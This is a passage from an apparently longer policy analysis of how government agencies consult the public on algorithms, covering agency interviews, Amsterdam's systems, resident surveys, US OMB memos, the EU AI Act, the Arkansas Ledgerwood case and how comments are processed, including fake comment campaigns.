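Some of the staff wanted much more involvement. The researcher who had watched analysts miss the point thought agencies tend to pick outcomes that suit themselves, such as federal targets. The researcher told the interviewers that "people are tired of me saying" this, and that some colleagues might not take feedback from "non-technical" people seriously. If other agencies have employees like this, a resident with a good objection may have an ally on the staff who is also being ignored.

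One objection did stop a tool, because the person who raised it was in charge. An agency had built a model to help screen reports of child abuse. A director who had been a teenage parent, and whose family had once come to the attention of child services, wondered how the model would have affected them, and the agency never used it. The leader who told this story thought the director was mistaken, because the model would have rated that family as extremely low risk. The story doesn't establish who was right. A parent with the same history but no job at the agency could have raised the same objection, but no one would have had to answer it.

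Sometimes a politician notices a possible fault in an algorithm's results, but the agency has no way to check it. One city bought a tool that rated the condition of its roads, and a city council member noticed that the scores directed investment to some of the wealthiest neighborhoods. The city asked the company for an explanation, but the company refused because the information was proprietary.

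Lawyers can discourage openness too. Some agencies' attorneys had advised them not to build a new decision tool because it could produce information that someone might use against them in court. An agency with that concern may also not want residents' warnings on file.

Three agencies out of 19 is a small sample, and those three were willing to take part. An agency fighting a lawsuit over its algorithm, for example, has good reason not to respond to researchers. Kawakami and colleagues suspect that the three were more advanced than most in thinking about responsible AI. If so, the obstacles are probably at least as common at other agencies, which may be less eager to remove them.

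### What workers meant and what leaders heard

Leaders and developers in the study explained why they thought frontline staff disliked AI tools. One leader said it was hard to convince "non-data people" that a data-driven approach had merit. A developer said workers feared for their jobs, even though the agency repeatedly told them the tool would only inform their decisions. The developer also thought popular media had given people the idea that machine learning was all-knowing.

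The workers who had tried out new tools described other problems. One said that the tool would be only as good as its data and that somebody had to make sure staff entered the data consistently, a task the worker compared to death by a thousand cuts. This worker had heard that using the tool was just a matter of pushing a button. Another, who had tested a tool that advised on returning children from foster care to their parents, expected lawyers to quote a reassuring score in court while caseworkers were warning of violence in the home.

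These are criticisms of the data, the workload and the use of the score. None depends on how the model works inside, so explaining machine learning better wouldn't address them. At another agency, someone had proposed software to fill in the data automatically, but the developers didn't control the system that held the records.

The agencies asked staff for feedback, but usually late in development. Supervisors checked whether the factors a model weighted most heavily made sense, and workers tested tools that were nearly finished. One worker said that colleagues tried the tool without really evaluating it. Those colleagues may have feared insulting the developers, lacked time, or not known what kind of comments the developers wanted. Workers would have preferred to comment earlier, on what the model should predict and whether they could overrule it. A developer who saw only how little staff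 said during the pilot could easily have concluded that they had few objections.

The gap between the two accounts may be smaller than it looks. The frontline participants were few, apparently came mostly from one agency, and knew more about the tools than most of their colleagues. Many other workers may really fear losing their jobs. Still, a leader who attributes every complaint to this fear will miss complaints about data entry.

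The same misreading could easily affect residents' feedback. Officials have less contact with residents than with their own staff, and a parent under investigation has stronger reasons to keep quiet than a caseworker does. Allegheny County may already have misread a shelter resident this way when it answered a point about why people go to the hospital as if it were a complaint about bias. Nobody has yet compared officials' and residents' accounts of the same objection, as this study did with leaders' and workers' views. An agency could do so with little effort by writing down each objection in its own words and asking the person who raised it whether that was what they meant.

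### Doubts and blind spots in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's officials had more experience of consulting residents. From May to September 2022, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, interviewed 17 city employees who worked with AI, ten of them in innovation and research. Each watched a two-minute film about an imaginary car whose cameras detect garbage on the street. In the film, residents object to the car, discuss their concerns with a city representative and get the system improved. Employees then talked about what would prevent this from happening in reality. (The film may have encouraged sympathy for the idea, since every complaint in it leads to an improvement.)

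Employees who developed systems thought citizen feedback could remove blind spots and reveal new requirements. The city already commonly tested early versions of its in-house systems with citizen representatives.

But nine of the 17 pointed to limits on what citizens could contribute. People see only how a system affects them, and may not know that an algorithm took part in the decision. Performance measures are also hard to understand. One employee gave the example of a model with an "intersection over union" of 0.8. This measures how well the outline a model draws around an object matches the true outline. Suppose a garbage bag covers 90 small squares of a photo, the model's outline also covers 90, and 80 squares are in both. Together the two outlines cover 100 squares, so the score is 80/100, or 0.8. The score measures only how closely the model outlined that bag, so the model could outline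 every bag it finds this well and still miss half the bags on the street.

People inside the city government had been describing the 0.8 as 80% accuracy. The example shows that performance measures confuse officials as well as residents, and that the city needs to explain them to both.

Some residents and civic groups believed that the city's parking enforcement cars recorded what people in the street looked like, which employees said was false. The mistake was understandable, because the photos that drivers can see when they appeal a parking fine can include bystanders, whom the city has to make unrecognizable.

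Employees also worried about who complains. Affluent neighborhoods report stray garbage more often and get better service as a result. A car that scanned every neighborhood for garbage would help correct this, but if residents could then contest where the city sent its trucks, the affluent ones might regain their advantage. Some employees therefore didn't want individual reports to lead directly to changes in a system. Others thought a change could be justified if it benefited most people. One said that after ten complaints the city should at least consider that something might be wrong. That seems right, even if the complaints come from the residents who usually complain, because ten are enough reason to check the system.

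Employees said that the city often didn't act on residents' complaints even when they were correct, because responsibility was split among departments. The fault-tracking software accepted reports from staff who reviewed a system's output but not directly from residents, and the city had no way to use residents' corrections to retrain a model. Even a successful pilot could take three to five years to reach daily use.

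In these interviews, at least one city employee felt that the Participation Council had advised against a proposal because its members did not fully understand the design, despite the city's considerable efforts to explain it. The employee had worked on the proposal, which was almost certainly for Smart Check, the city's welfare model. The employee said this before the 2023 pilot revealed bias.

The employee may have been right that members misunderstood parts of the model. But a better explanation of the design wouldn't have answered the council's objection to processing so much personal data to find so little fraud.

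### A guidebook of questions

Many of the US agencies' obstacles came from discussing a tool with outsiders too late or not at all. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, tried to move those discussions to the stage when an agency is deciding whether to build or adopt a tool. Between November 2022 and June 2023 they worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers (including social work students with field experience) and 11 community advocates. The agency staff included people from the interview study, so the guidebook isn't independent evidence of the same obstacles.

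Together they produced 132 questions on four topics. For each topic, the guidebook lists the groups whose expertise an agency needs at a minimum.

| Topic | Questions | Groups needed at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | Agency leaders, AI staff, frontline workers, community members |
| Society and law | 38 | AI staff, frontline workers, community members, legal experts |
| Data and modeling | 18 | AI staff |
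| Governance after launch | 24 | Agency leaders, AI staff, frontline workers |

Several questions would have been useful in Allegheny County. When will the agency start to involve the people affected, and how far does the tool serve the agency's aims as opposed to theirs? What burden will taking part place on people whom the agency has harmed, and can meetings take place outside working hours? Another is how the agency is weighting false alarms against missed cases (the ratio *k*, which statisticians can't supply), given what each kind of error means for the people concerned.

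The minimum list for data leaves out community members, although people in the Allegheny focus groups and interviews pointed out missing and outdated records, among other faults. The list for governance, which covers whether the tool is having unintended consequences, also leaves them out. An agency can still invite them, and one of the data questions is who should help decide which facts to leave out. But an agency that follows only the minimum would hear from residents about values and miss much of their situated knowledge.

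The guidebook is also for conversations among staff, at least in its first version. Staff hold a workshop, then write and publish a recommendation. The agency invites the public to comment only after that, in meetings or anonymously online. Residents would still be consulted earlier than in Allegheny County, where the developers had already built the model when the focus groups met, but they would be responding to a recommendation staff had already agreed on.

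A community advocate who helped with the questions said that agencies tend to put off involving the community until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created." The advocate also complained that agencies bring people in and then never follow up. An agency leader admitted that staff used to say the community was informing their work, until they realized that the people they were hearing from weren't necessarily the ones their decisions affected.

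The agencies planned to try the guidebook, but Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether it changes any decisions. An agency could answer all 132 questions thoughtfully and still build the tool it originally wanted.

### What officials support and what they staff

Surveys reach many more officials than interviews do, but most recent ones cover public engagement in general. In spring 2025, CLOSUP, a policy center at the University of Michigan, surveyed officials in 1,328 of the state's counties, cities, townships and villages, a response rate of 72%. According to its report, *Local officials in Michigan report plummeting engagement with residents despite myriad methods* (2025), 38% were satisfied with residents' engagement, down from 58% in 2012. Officials complained that the same people kept turning up, and some wished residents would get involved earlier in making policy.

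Three-quarters of rural officials said that nobody in their local government was responsible for engaging residents. Among urban governments, 22% had dedicated staff for this, and another 50% had staff who did it as part of their job. A local government with nobody in this role is unlikely to organize a meeting about a model's error rates.

Officials also put less into practice than they say they support. In CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2025), a national survey from September 2025, 80% of local officials saw value in online calendars for residents, 75% in recordings of board meetings and 74% in livestreams. Yet many communities had none of these, though they are much easier to provide than a consultation on an algorithm. So even if the US agency staff who told interviewers they wanted to involve the community were sincere, that is poor evidence that they will do it.

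Officials may also use "engagement" to mean something other than asking for feedback. In the *AI in Local Gov Survey Summary Report*, 55% of respondents said AI had potential in resident engagement, more than chose any other area. Their examples included chatbots that answer common questions. A chatbot can tell an applicant how to get on the housing list, but it doesn't give the applicant a say in how the county ranks people. In the same survey, 77% named a lack of AI awareness and understanding as a barrier to using AI, so some officials may not feel able to explain a model to the public.

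Eric Gordon, who has spent nearly two decades designing public meetings for local governments, writes in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (2026) that officials gain politically from holding a meeting but very little from analyzing what people said. He adds that they fear listening would commit them to more than they can deliver. This is one practitioner's opinion, and he has written a book on how institutions should listen. But the fear is plausible, because an agency that publishes a good objection has to explain itself if it does nothing about it.

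*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of official documents on public technology in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland, argues a related point, that agencies turn participation into meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports, which don't preserve what the community was trying to say. The study's Allegheny documents concern child abuse screening, but the county's FAQ on the housing tool, which lists 14 stakeholder meetings, has the same weakness. By contrast, the county's 2020 report on its focus groups set out people's objections, so outsiders can still check the county's replies.

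Gordon also describes Evanston, Illinois, which managed better. In 2022 the city obtained health data showing that life expectancy in its mostly Black Fifth Ward was 16 years below the city's average. Before releasing the data, the city invited residents to examine it, add what they knew about the area and discuss the consequences. Gordon reports that residents were then generally willing to work with the city on the problem. Because the data described a neighborhood and didn't rank individuals, residents had less reason to compete with one another than housing applicants do.

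### What residents say they want

For *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), Lin, Schwanke and colleagues emailed 7,982 people on a University of Pittsburgh registry of research volunteers in April 2021, about eight months after the housing tool launched. By early May, 1,566 residents had completed the survey, a response rate of 19.6%. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income.

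Only 8% said they knew of an algorithm the city or county used to help make decisions, and another 25% weren't sure. But when the researchers showed people a list of such tools, 52% had heard of the smart traffic lights and only 34% had heard of none. Evidently many people knew about a system without thinking of it as an algorithm, so more than 8% knew of one. Respondents knew much less about the tools that most affect people's lives.

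Among respondents, 65% were concerned about a lack of public involvement and 73% about a lack of transparency. To measure the first, the researchers asked whether people agreed that they were concerned "there will not be enough public involvement" in creating and maintaining the tools. That statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawbacks to public involvement and doesn't commit anyone to attending a meeting. Respondents might have answered differently if asked to weigh public involvement against a year's delay or the judgment of specialists.

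The sample is another reason to treat the 65% as approximate. Everyone on the registry had volunteered for research, and four-fifths of those invited didn't finish the survey. If only half of those who didn't finish shared the concern, the figure for everyone invited would be about 53%, ignoring the weighting. Weighting can correct for having too few older or Black respondents, but not for other differences between people who answered and people who didn't. About a fifth of the registry had no email address on file, and these people were more often older, African American and less educated. The registry probably included few people living in shelters.

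Among respondents, 71% approved of algorithms in transportation, but only 37% approved of them in social services or criminal justice. Strong opposition was more common among non-white respondents.

| Share who strongly disagreed with using algorithms in | White respondents | Non-white groups |
|---|---|---|
| Public housing | 4% | 11–15% |
| Social services | 6% | 11–13% |
| Criminal justice | 7% | 17–21% |

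Non-white respondents were also about 1.9 times as likely as white respondents to know about the use of public algorithms, and gender minorities were more aware and more disapproving than other respondents. This is some evidence against the idea that opposition comes mainly from ignorance, although people can know that an algorithm is used without understanding it. A countywide average also partly hides the views of the groups who object most, though strong opponents were a minority even in those groups.

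Lin and colleagues report that people who had dealt with public housing were far more likely than others to have heard of the algorithms used there. But a general survey includes few of these people.

A survey in Detroit has a better sample and more recent answers. The Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 22 Toplines* (2025) reports the answers of 2,158 residents from a panel that began as a random sample of the city's addresses. The response rate was 69.2%, though everyone invited had already agreed to join the panel. *Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* (2026), a summary by the Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy, reports that 41% were neutral or unsure whether AI's benefits to society outweigh its risks. Ha, Fan and Ostfeld (2026), in *Detroiters' Cautious and Conditional Support for Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, also emphasize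 that opinions depend heavily on the use. Support was 57% for finding missing children, 38% for identifying crime suspects and 30% for managing water and wastewater, according to Smart Cities Dive. An agency that asked only whether people support AI in government would learn very little about their views on any particular tool.

The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) concerns decisions closer to those of a welfare agency. Its 1,198 participants each considered government decisions on taxes, welfare and bail. In 49% of their answers they wanted the government to use less AI, and in 19% they wanted more. They also tended to agree that people were losing control over important government decisions, averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale. But that average includes answers from people who had read about human decision-makers, so AI can't be the only cause. In healthcare,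 *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that about half of Americans feel they have little or no control over how AI is used in their care.

People who want a say in AI may not make time to give it. A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters found agreement across parties that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) notes that the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The organization behind the poll belongs to a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The poll was also about AI development generally, and someone who depends on a housing score may rank that score much higher than the average voter ranks AI.

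Residents may also want to know whether taking part is worthwhile before they commit. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), 72 people described what they wanted to learn from an AI tool about their local government. Fourteen asked about the council's decisions and their results, while only four asked how to participate. The question was about information, so the other 68 might still have been willing to attend a meeting. But one participant wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions," which is the follow-up the community advocate said agencies never provide.

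## What the rules require and how agencies process comments

Agencies may have to consult the public even when they see little reason to. Governments in the United States, Canada and Europe have set rules for public algorithms, and much older laws let people comment on a regulation before an agency adopts it. To comply, agencies produce inventories, notices and written responses. These records are good evidence that an agency took a required step, but it is usually hard to tell from them whether anyone considered what people said.

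### Two memos for US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, set out its first detailed rules for agencies' own AI in memo M-24-10 (Young, 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Its strictest requirements covered "rights-impacting" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for deciding who gets services such as housing.

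Agencies had to consult the communities affected by such a system. They also had to ask the public for feedback "where appropriate" while designing, developing and using the system, and take that feedback into account. They had to ask about both the system and its safeguards, including any way for people to opt out. If an agency concluded from the feedback that a use would do more harm than good, it was supposed to drop that use.

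An agency can't ask people suspected of fraud how it should investigate them, so Young suggested in the memo that consulting a representative group might be appropriate instead. Amsterdam had already done this when it took its welfare model to the Participation Council.

OMB asked for comments on its own draft. According to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), it received 208 written submissions in about a month and published a response to them the day it issued the final memo.

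The duty to consult was short-lived. Agencies had to comply by December 1, 2024, and OMB replaced the memo on April 3, 2025. Agencies could also request an extension of up to a year, and ICTworks' *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 206 uses that received one. For many of those uses, the duty may never have taken effect.

The replacement, M-25-21, merges AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one "high-impact" category (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*).

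| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views | Affected communities and the public | End users and the public |
| Duty | Consult the communities; ask the public where appropriate | Provide an option to submit feedback where appropriate |
| Systems | Rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Use of feedback | Inform decisions; drop uses that do more harm than good | Inform decisions |
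| Main exceptions | Waivers, and extensions of up to a year | Waivers, and limited pilots |

The first memo required an agency to approach the people affected, but the second lets it wait for them to write in. An applicant who has never heard of the algorithm is unlikely to do so. "End users" may also be the agency's own staff, who often operate the system.

Both memos suggest similar methods, including public hearings, watching people use a system, and a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet. The sheet might work for a website, but it would be a poor way to learn whether an emergency room visit is a good proxy for illness, because people would describe their own experience without being told anything about the model.

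The newer memo requires agencies to provide an option for feedback, but an agency can do so without consulting anyone. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, slightly understates this requirement by describing the memo as encouraging consultation and feedback. Langevin also considers the newer memo's waivers more permissive, but both memos use the same test: a requirement can be waived if it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

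The exception for pilots is a bigger change. An agency can run a pilot of limited scale and duration without the usual safeguards if its chief AI officer approves, though it should apply them where practicable. People who interact with the AI should be able to opt out "when possible". Amsterdam's experience suggests that a pilot is a bad time to skip consultation. The city's pilot revealed biases that nobody had predicted, and people could have commented on those results before the city decided whether to continue.

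The two memos don't apply to counties, so they don't cover Allegheny's housing tool. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so a veteran whose agency never asked for feedback can complain to the agency or to Congress but can't sue the agency under the memo.

### Which systems the duty covers

M-25-21 presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including deciding who gets access to public housing and detecting fraud in government services. But the presumption holds only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the decision, and agencies judge for themselves whether it is.

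Just Security, a law and policy publication, points out that *a* principal basis need only be an important factor, not the main one. It found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had read the phrase more narrowly under the earlier rules, often seeming to treat a tool as outside the category if a person reviewed its output. On that reading, a child abuse screening score might not count, because a worker looks at it before deciding whether to investigate. Yet caseworkers told Stapleton and colleagues that they might follow a high score to protect themselves.

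In the 2025 federal AI inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had decided were not. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Brookings Institution researcher Valerie Wirtschafter called the "principal basis" definition of high-impact AI "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's policies, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision at all. FedScoop reported separately that DHS used the exemption heavily.

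Several agencies revised their inventories around April 2026, when they had to bring high-impact uses into compliance or stop them. Some removed the high-impact label from a use, but that change doesn't show whether they were correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

Federal hiring is a recent example. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses of AI presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the AI only assists a person who makes the real decision. But rejected applicants can't easily tell whether a person made the decision, and if the agency is wrong about that, they also lose the option to give feedback.

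### What agencies report about consultation

Agencies other than the Defense Department and intelligence agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted 3,611 uses in the 2025 lists. Agencies called 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services called only two of its 447 uses high-impact.

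| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies reported established consultation for 11% of high-impact uses, or 37% of those for which they gave any answer. Many of the blanks may be legitimate, although AI Analytics treats them as silence. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required an answer only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed, and most federal AI uses were not. A blank can mean that a system was still in development, that the agency ignored the question, or that it consulted people and didn't report it.

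The 47 positive answers are also hard to interpret. OMB asked what an agency had done to get and use feedback from the public and the system's users, and agencies chose from a list of options. An agency that tested a tool on its own clerks could reasonably report having taken a step. OMB didn't ask who had taken part, what they objected to or whether anything changed. If it added one line for the most important objection and the agency's answer, outsiders would learn much more from that than from the count.

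Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who have written a book on AI and democracy, take a bleaker view in *AI Use by the US Government* (Schneier on Security, 2026), concluding that agencies generally don't consult the public in practice. Of the uses they picked out as worrying, only the Bureau of Prisons' plan to predict misconduct by new inmates even proposed to involve the public. Their examples weren't a random sample, so they can't establish how common consultation is. But they are right that few people would find the inventory, and that a description of one or two sentences gives readers little to comment on.

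Some entries are also updated too late. US immigration authorities began using a translation tool in June 2025, but the earlier inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. A critic quoted by FedScoop said the tool had been in use for a year before the public inventory showed this. People interviewed through the tool could have noticed mistranslations that its developers missed, but they could not have learned from the inventory that it was in use.

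Agencies also publish plans for complying with M-25-21. Most date from September and October 2025, and agencies must update them every two years, so the next full set is due in 2027. FedScoop found that agencies differed in how they identified high-impact AI, and several small agencies said they had none. Langevin's comparison of four plans covers waivers and risk reviews. The Department of Labor, for example, had an impact assessment form, but the completed assessments didn't appear to be public. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the department consulted affected people.

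### Canada, Europe and France

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people. Departments must assess a system's risks and explain its benefits. Schneier and Sanders write that they must also consult "certain stakeholders" from the beginning, but that there is no public comment period and no duty to respond substantively to feedback. Because "stakeholders" is a loose term, a department might meet the requirement by consulting specialists or other officials without speaking to any applicants.

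The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most high-risk AI systems. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms those groups could suffer, and how people will oversee the system. They must also plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how to handle complaints. Article 27, which creates this duty, doesn't require them to consult the affected groups. The Act's nonbinding preamble suggests that they could involve representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organizations.

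| Rule | Consulting affected people |
|---|---|
| M-24-10 (US, replaced) | Required for rights-impacting AI, unless waived |
| M-25-21 (US) | Not required, but people must have an option to give feedback where appropriate |
| Canada's directive | Some consultation required, but not necessarily with affected people |
| EU AI Act | Left out of the duty; encouraged in the preamble |

An assessment written entirely inside an agency can be thorough and still miss what people know from experience. An official who has to list the possible harms to applicants may guess that some people will have no records. But shelter residents in Allegheny pointed out that some people visit hospitals for shelter, which a careful official with no experience of homelessness might not think of.

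France has taken another route with its 2016 Digital Republic Act, which drew on an online public consultation. Schneier and Sanders describe the act as arguably the international gold standard. It requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm was used in a decision about them, let them appeal to a human reviewer, and disclose the algorithm on request. These rights are not a form of consultation, but a person who knows about the algorithm and can obtain its rules is much better placed to criticize it, and an appeal forces an official to answer.

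### When an algorithm counts as a rule

US federal agencies have had to consult the public on regulations since 1946, under the Administrative Procedure Act. The usual procedure, notice and comment, has five steps:

1. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice gives the text of the proposed rule or describes the subjects and issues involved.
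2. Anyone may send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. They don't need a lawyer, any expertise or a personal stake.
3. The agency considers the comments and decides whether to change the rule.
4. It publishes the final rule with an explanation, which has to answer the significant points people raised.
5. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to check that the agency followed the procedure and gave reasonable grounds.

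This is stronger than M-25-21 because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The agency still makes the decision, though, so this is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

The Act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that carries out, interprets or sets law or policy. That could describe many algorithms, but agencies can skip notice and comment for general statements of policy and for rules about their own internal procedures. Courts therefore look largely at whether something binds the agency or changes people's rights. A formula that fixes how many hours of care each patient gets looks like a binding rule, but a score looks more like internal advice if caseworkers may freely ignore it.

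The Act doesn't cover counties. Even if it did, the Allegheny tool would be hard to classify, because staff can question a score but usually can't do much about it. Updates are hard to classify too. Refitting a model on new data may be routine maintenance, but giving future homelessness half the weight in the score changes the policy, and an agency could do both in the same software release.

The Act's notice-and-comment requirement also doesn't apply to matters relating to public benefits, grants, loans or contracts. This is a large exception, and it covers the services this dispute is mostly about. Some programs' own laws require comments anyway. HHS had voluntarily followed the procedure for such matters since 1971, but withdrew that policy in 2025.

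### A notice that left out the method

States have similar laws, and an Arkansas case shows what can happen when an agency doesn't tell people what they are commenting on. Arkansas pays for helpers who assist people with disabilities at home with bathing, eating and getting out of bed, so that they don't have to move to a nursing home. Nurses used to assess each person and set their hours of help. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups with fixed hours, based on the answers from an assessment.

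Many people lost hours even though their condition hadn't improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and several others sued, arguing that the department had not properly told the public about the change. The department had published a notice about the new program and taken comments, but it didn't disclose in the notice that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court agreed that the plaintiffs were likely to win on this point and upheld a lower court's order temporarily barring the department from using the method on them. The department had a record of every formal step (a notice, a comment period and an adopted rule), but these steps didn't help people who couldn't have known what to object to.

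The litigation also revealed errors, including the software's mishandling of cerebral palsy, which gave some people too few hours. A patient reading a better notice probably wouldn't have found a coding error. But patients and their nurses could have warned that two people with the same diagnosis may need very different amounts of help, or asked the department to compare the new hours with the old ones before making any cuts. That comparison would have shown who was about to lose care, as the charts did for kidney patients in Dallas.

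The ruling has limits as a precedent for better consultation. The court decided only whether the department had given adequate notice, not whether the algorithm was fair. An agency that loses such a case can publish a fuller notice, take comments and adopt much the same formula. A technically complete notice may also be useless to most readers. The department could have printed every line of the algorithm without telling a patient that she might lose three hours of help a day.

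England's exam regulator had the reverse problem because it consulted people on its principles before it had a finished model. A useful notice would give both the method and a few worked examples.

### How agencies sort comments

Agency staff or contractors typically remove duplicate comments, group the rest by issue and write one answer to each issue. The legal test is whether a comment is significant, not how many people submit it. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a relevant point that could be a reason to change the rule if it were correct.

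Suppose a federal agency proposes a housing score and receives 12,000 comments. Copies of an advocacy group's letter opposing the score make up 11,000 of them, and another 999 are short messages for or against it. The last is from an outreach worker, who points out that the model doesn't count visits from street medicine teams. The agency can answer all 11,000 copies in one paragraph, but it should answer the outreach worker's comment separately, because leaving out those visits could make the score wrong.

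This favors the kind of feedback that people with situated knowledge are best able to give. It also means a group gains little legally by sending another copy of the same comment, though a large number may still impress a politician. An agency can reasonably treat the copies as one argument if it really answers that argument.

Objections about values are less likely to succeed. If commenters say that a jail booking shouldn't help anyone get a home, the agency can reply that it considered this view and gives priority to people at high risk of harm. A court will usually accept that answer if it is reasonable and the law allows the choice. The agency must explain its choice, but it doesn't have to show that it gave the commenters' values any weight.

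Accepting a comment can also create work. Courts require the final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so that people have a fair chance to comment on what the agency adopts. If a comment persuades an agency to replace its proxy outcomes altogether, the agency may have to publish a new notice and start again. Changing one figure is much easier, so officials have a reason to prefer small corrections even when they find a larger criticism convincing.

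Research on whether ordinary people's comments change rules is discouraging. Cuéllar (2005) found that members of the public raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, but their comments were less sophisticated than those from organizations, and sophisticated comments were more likely to succeed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 lower-profile federal rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and found that agencies tended to move toward what business commenters wanted. They found little sign that other commenters had similar influence.

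Neither finding proves that agencies dismiss people because they are non-experts. Businesses can afford lawyers who propose exact wording, and they may have talked to officials before the notice appeared. A study that compares comments with the final rule will also miss a layperson's point that an organization later repeated in more technical language. Still, an agency that relies on written comments should expect good objections in a form its staff find hard to use. Regulation Room's moderators helped with this problem by asking people follow-up questions.

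Hearings have a different bias. Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners*, by the planning scholar Tom Sanchez, cites a 2026 study of 115 California cities, which found that people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than average. The skew toward homeowners is a serious problem for a housing algorithm, since none of the applicants own a home.

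### AI on both sides of the comment process

Even without AI, agencies often fail to tell people what happened to their comments. *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* (Overney, 2025) reviews research in which officials struggle to make sense of large amounts of written feedback, and residents feel that theirs goes "into a void". Some officials hesitate to publish even a summary because they doubt that the comments are representative. That doubt is a reason to include a description of who commented. Withholding the summary leaves people with no evidence that anyone read their comments.

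AI could make reading comments much cheaper. In 2025 the UK government reported on a trial of Consult, its tool for sorting responses into themes. On a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the tool found nearly the same themes as officials. This is useful evidence that it can identify the main themes, but it doesn't show how well the tool picks up an unusual point.

In the invented housing docket, a program that sorted 11,999 comments correctly and missed only the outreach worker's would be 99.99% accurate, but it would have missed the comment most likely to improve the score. An agency should check rare comments separately. For example, staff could read everything the program marks as "other", plus a random sample of the rest, and ask some commenters whether the summary includes their point.

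Overney warns that AI can invent content and may not understand local conditions. People also misunderstand local conditions, as Allegheny County did when it misread a shelter resident's point about hospital visits. A program trained to copy the county's categories might repeat that error thousands of times, and the results would look consistent.

Using AI to process comments also creates a legal risk, because an agency must be able to explain why it rejected a significant objection. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports increasing concern that AI could make federal agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If one program filters the comments and another drafts the replies, the final document may answer every objection even though no official considered any of them, and the published record would not reveal this.

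AI also makes comments easier to write, which can help people whom written procedures exclude, such as an applicant who reads poorly but can tell a chatbot what is wrong with her file. Sanchez is more worried about abuse, and argues that AI has made public comment "easier to produce and much harder to trust". He contrasts public comment with the November 2026 elections, where each ballot came from a registered voter and counted once, and where voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 local measures.

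Large-scale impersonation began before modern chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to it. A college student on the other side submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

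Agencies aren't supposed to count comments as votes, so millions of identical fake comments should do less harm to a rule than fake votes would do to an election. Convincing stories about made-up experiences are a bigger problem. A false story about a dispatcher waking a driver, or about a hospital turning away a homeless patient, could send analysts looking for a problem that doesn't exist. If officials come to suspect every personal story, real drivers and patients will lose the main thing they have to offer. Checking a story against records protects against these harms better than trying to detect whether AI wrote the comment, since honest people may use AI and a false story can be written without it.

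### Local ordinances and a toolkit for residents

Local governments often buy software without giving residents any special notice. Even a large building project can be treated as routine. In December 2025, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, had a proposed data center on their consent agenda, which is for quick, uncontroversial items. Residents objected and asked for "the real information". Sanchez reports that the commissioners rejected the project 5–1 the next July, after a meeting of more than 12 hours. Residents can't see a scoring model being built, as they could a data center, so they depend even more on being told about it.

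*An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes Seattle's 2017 surveillance technology ordinance as one of the first and strongest. The city must publish a master list of its surveillance technologies and a report on the impact of each, with input from city staff and designated community representatives. Berkeley, Cambridge and Nashville have also passed surveillance technology ordinances.

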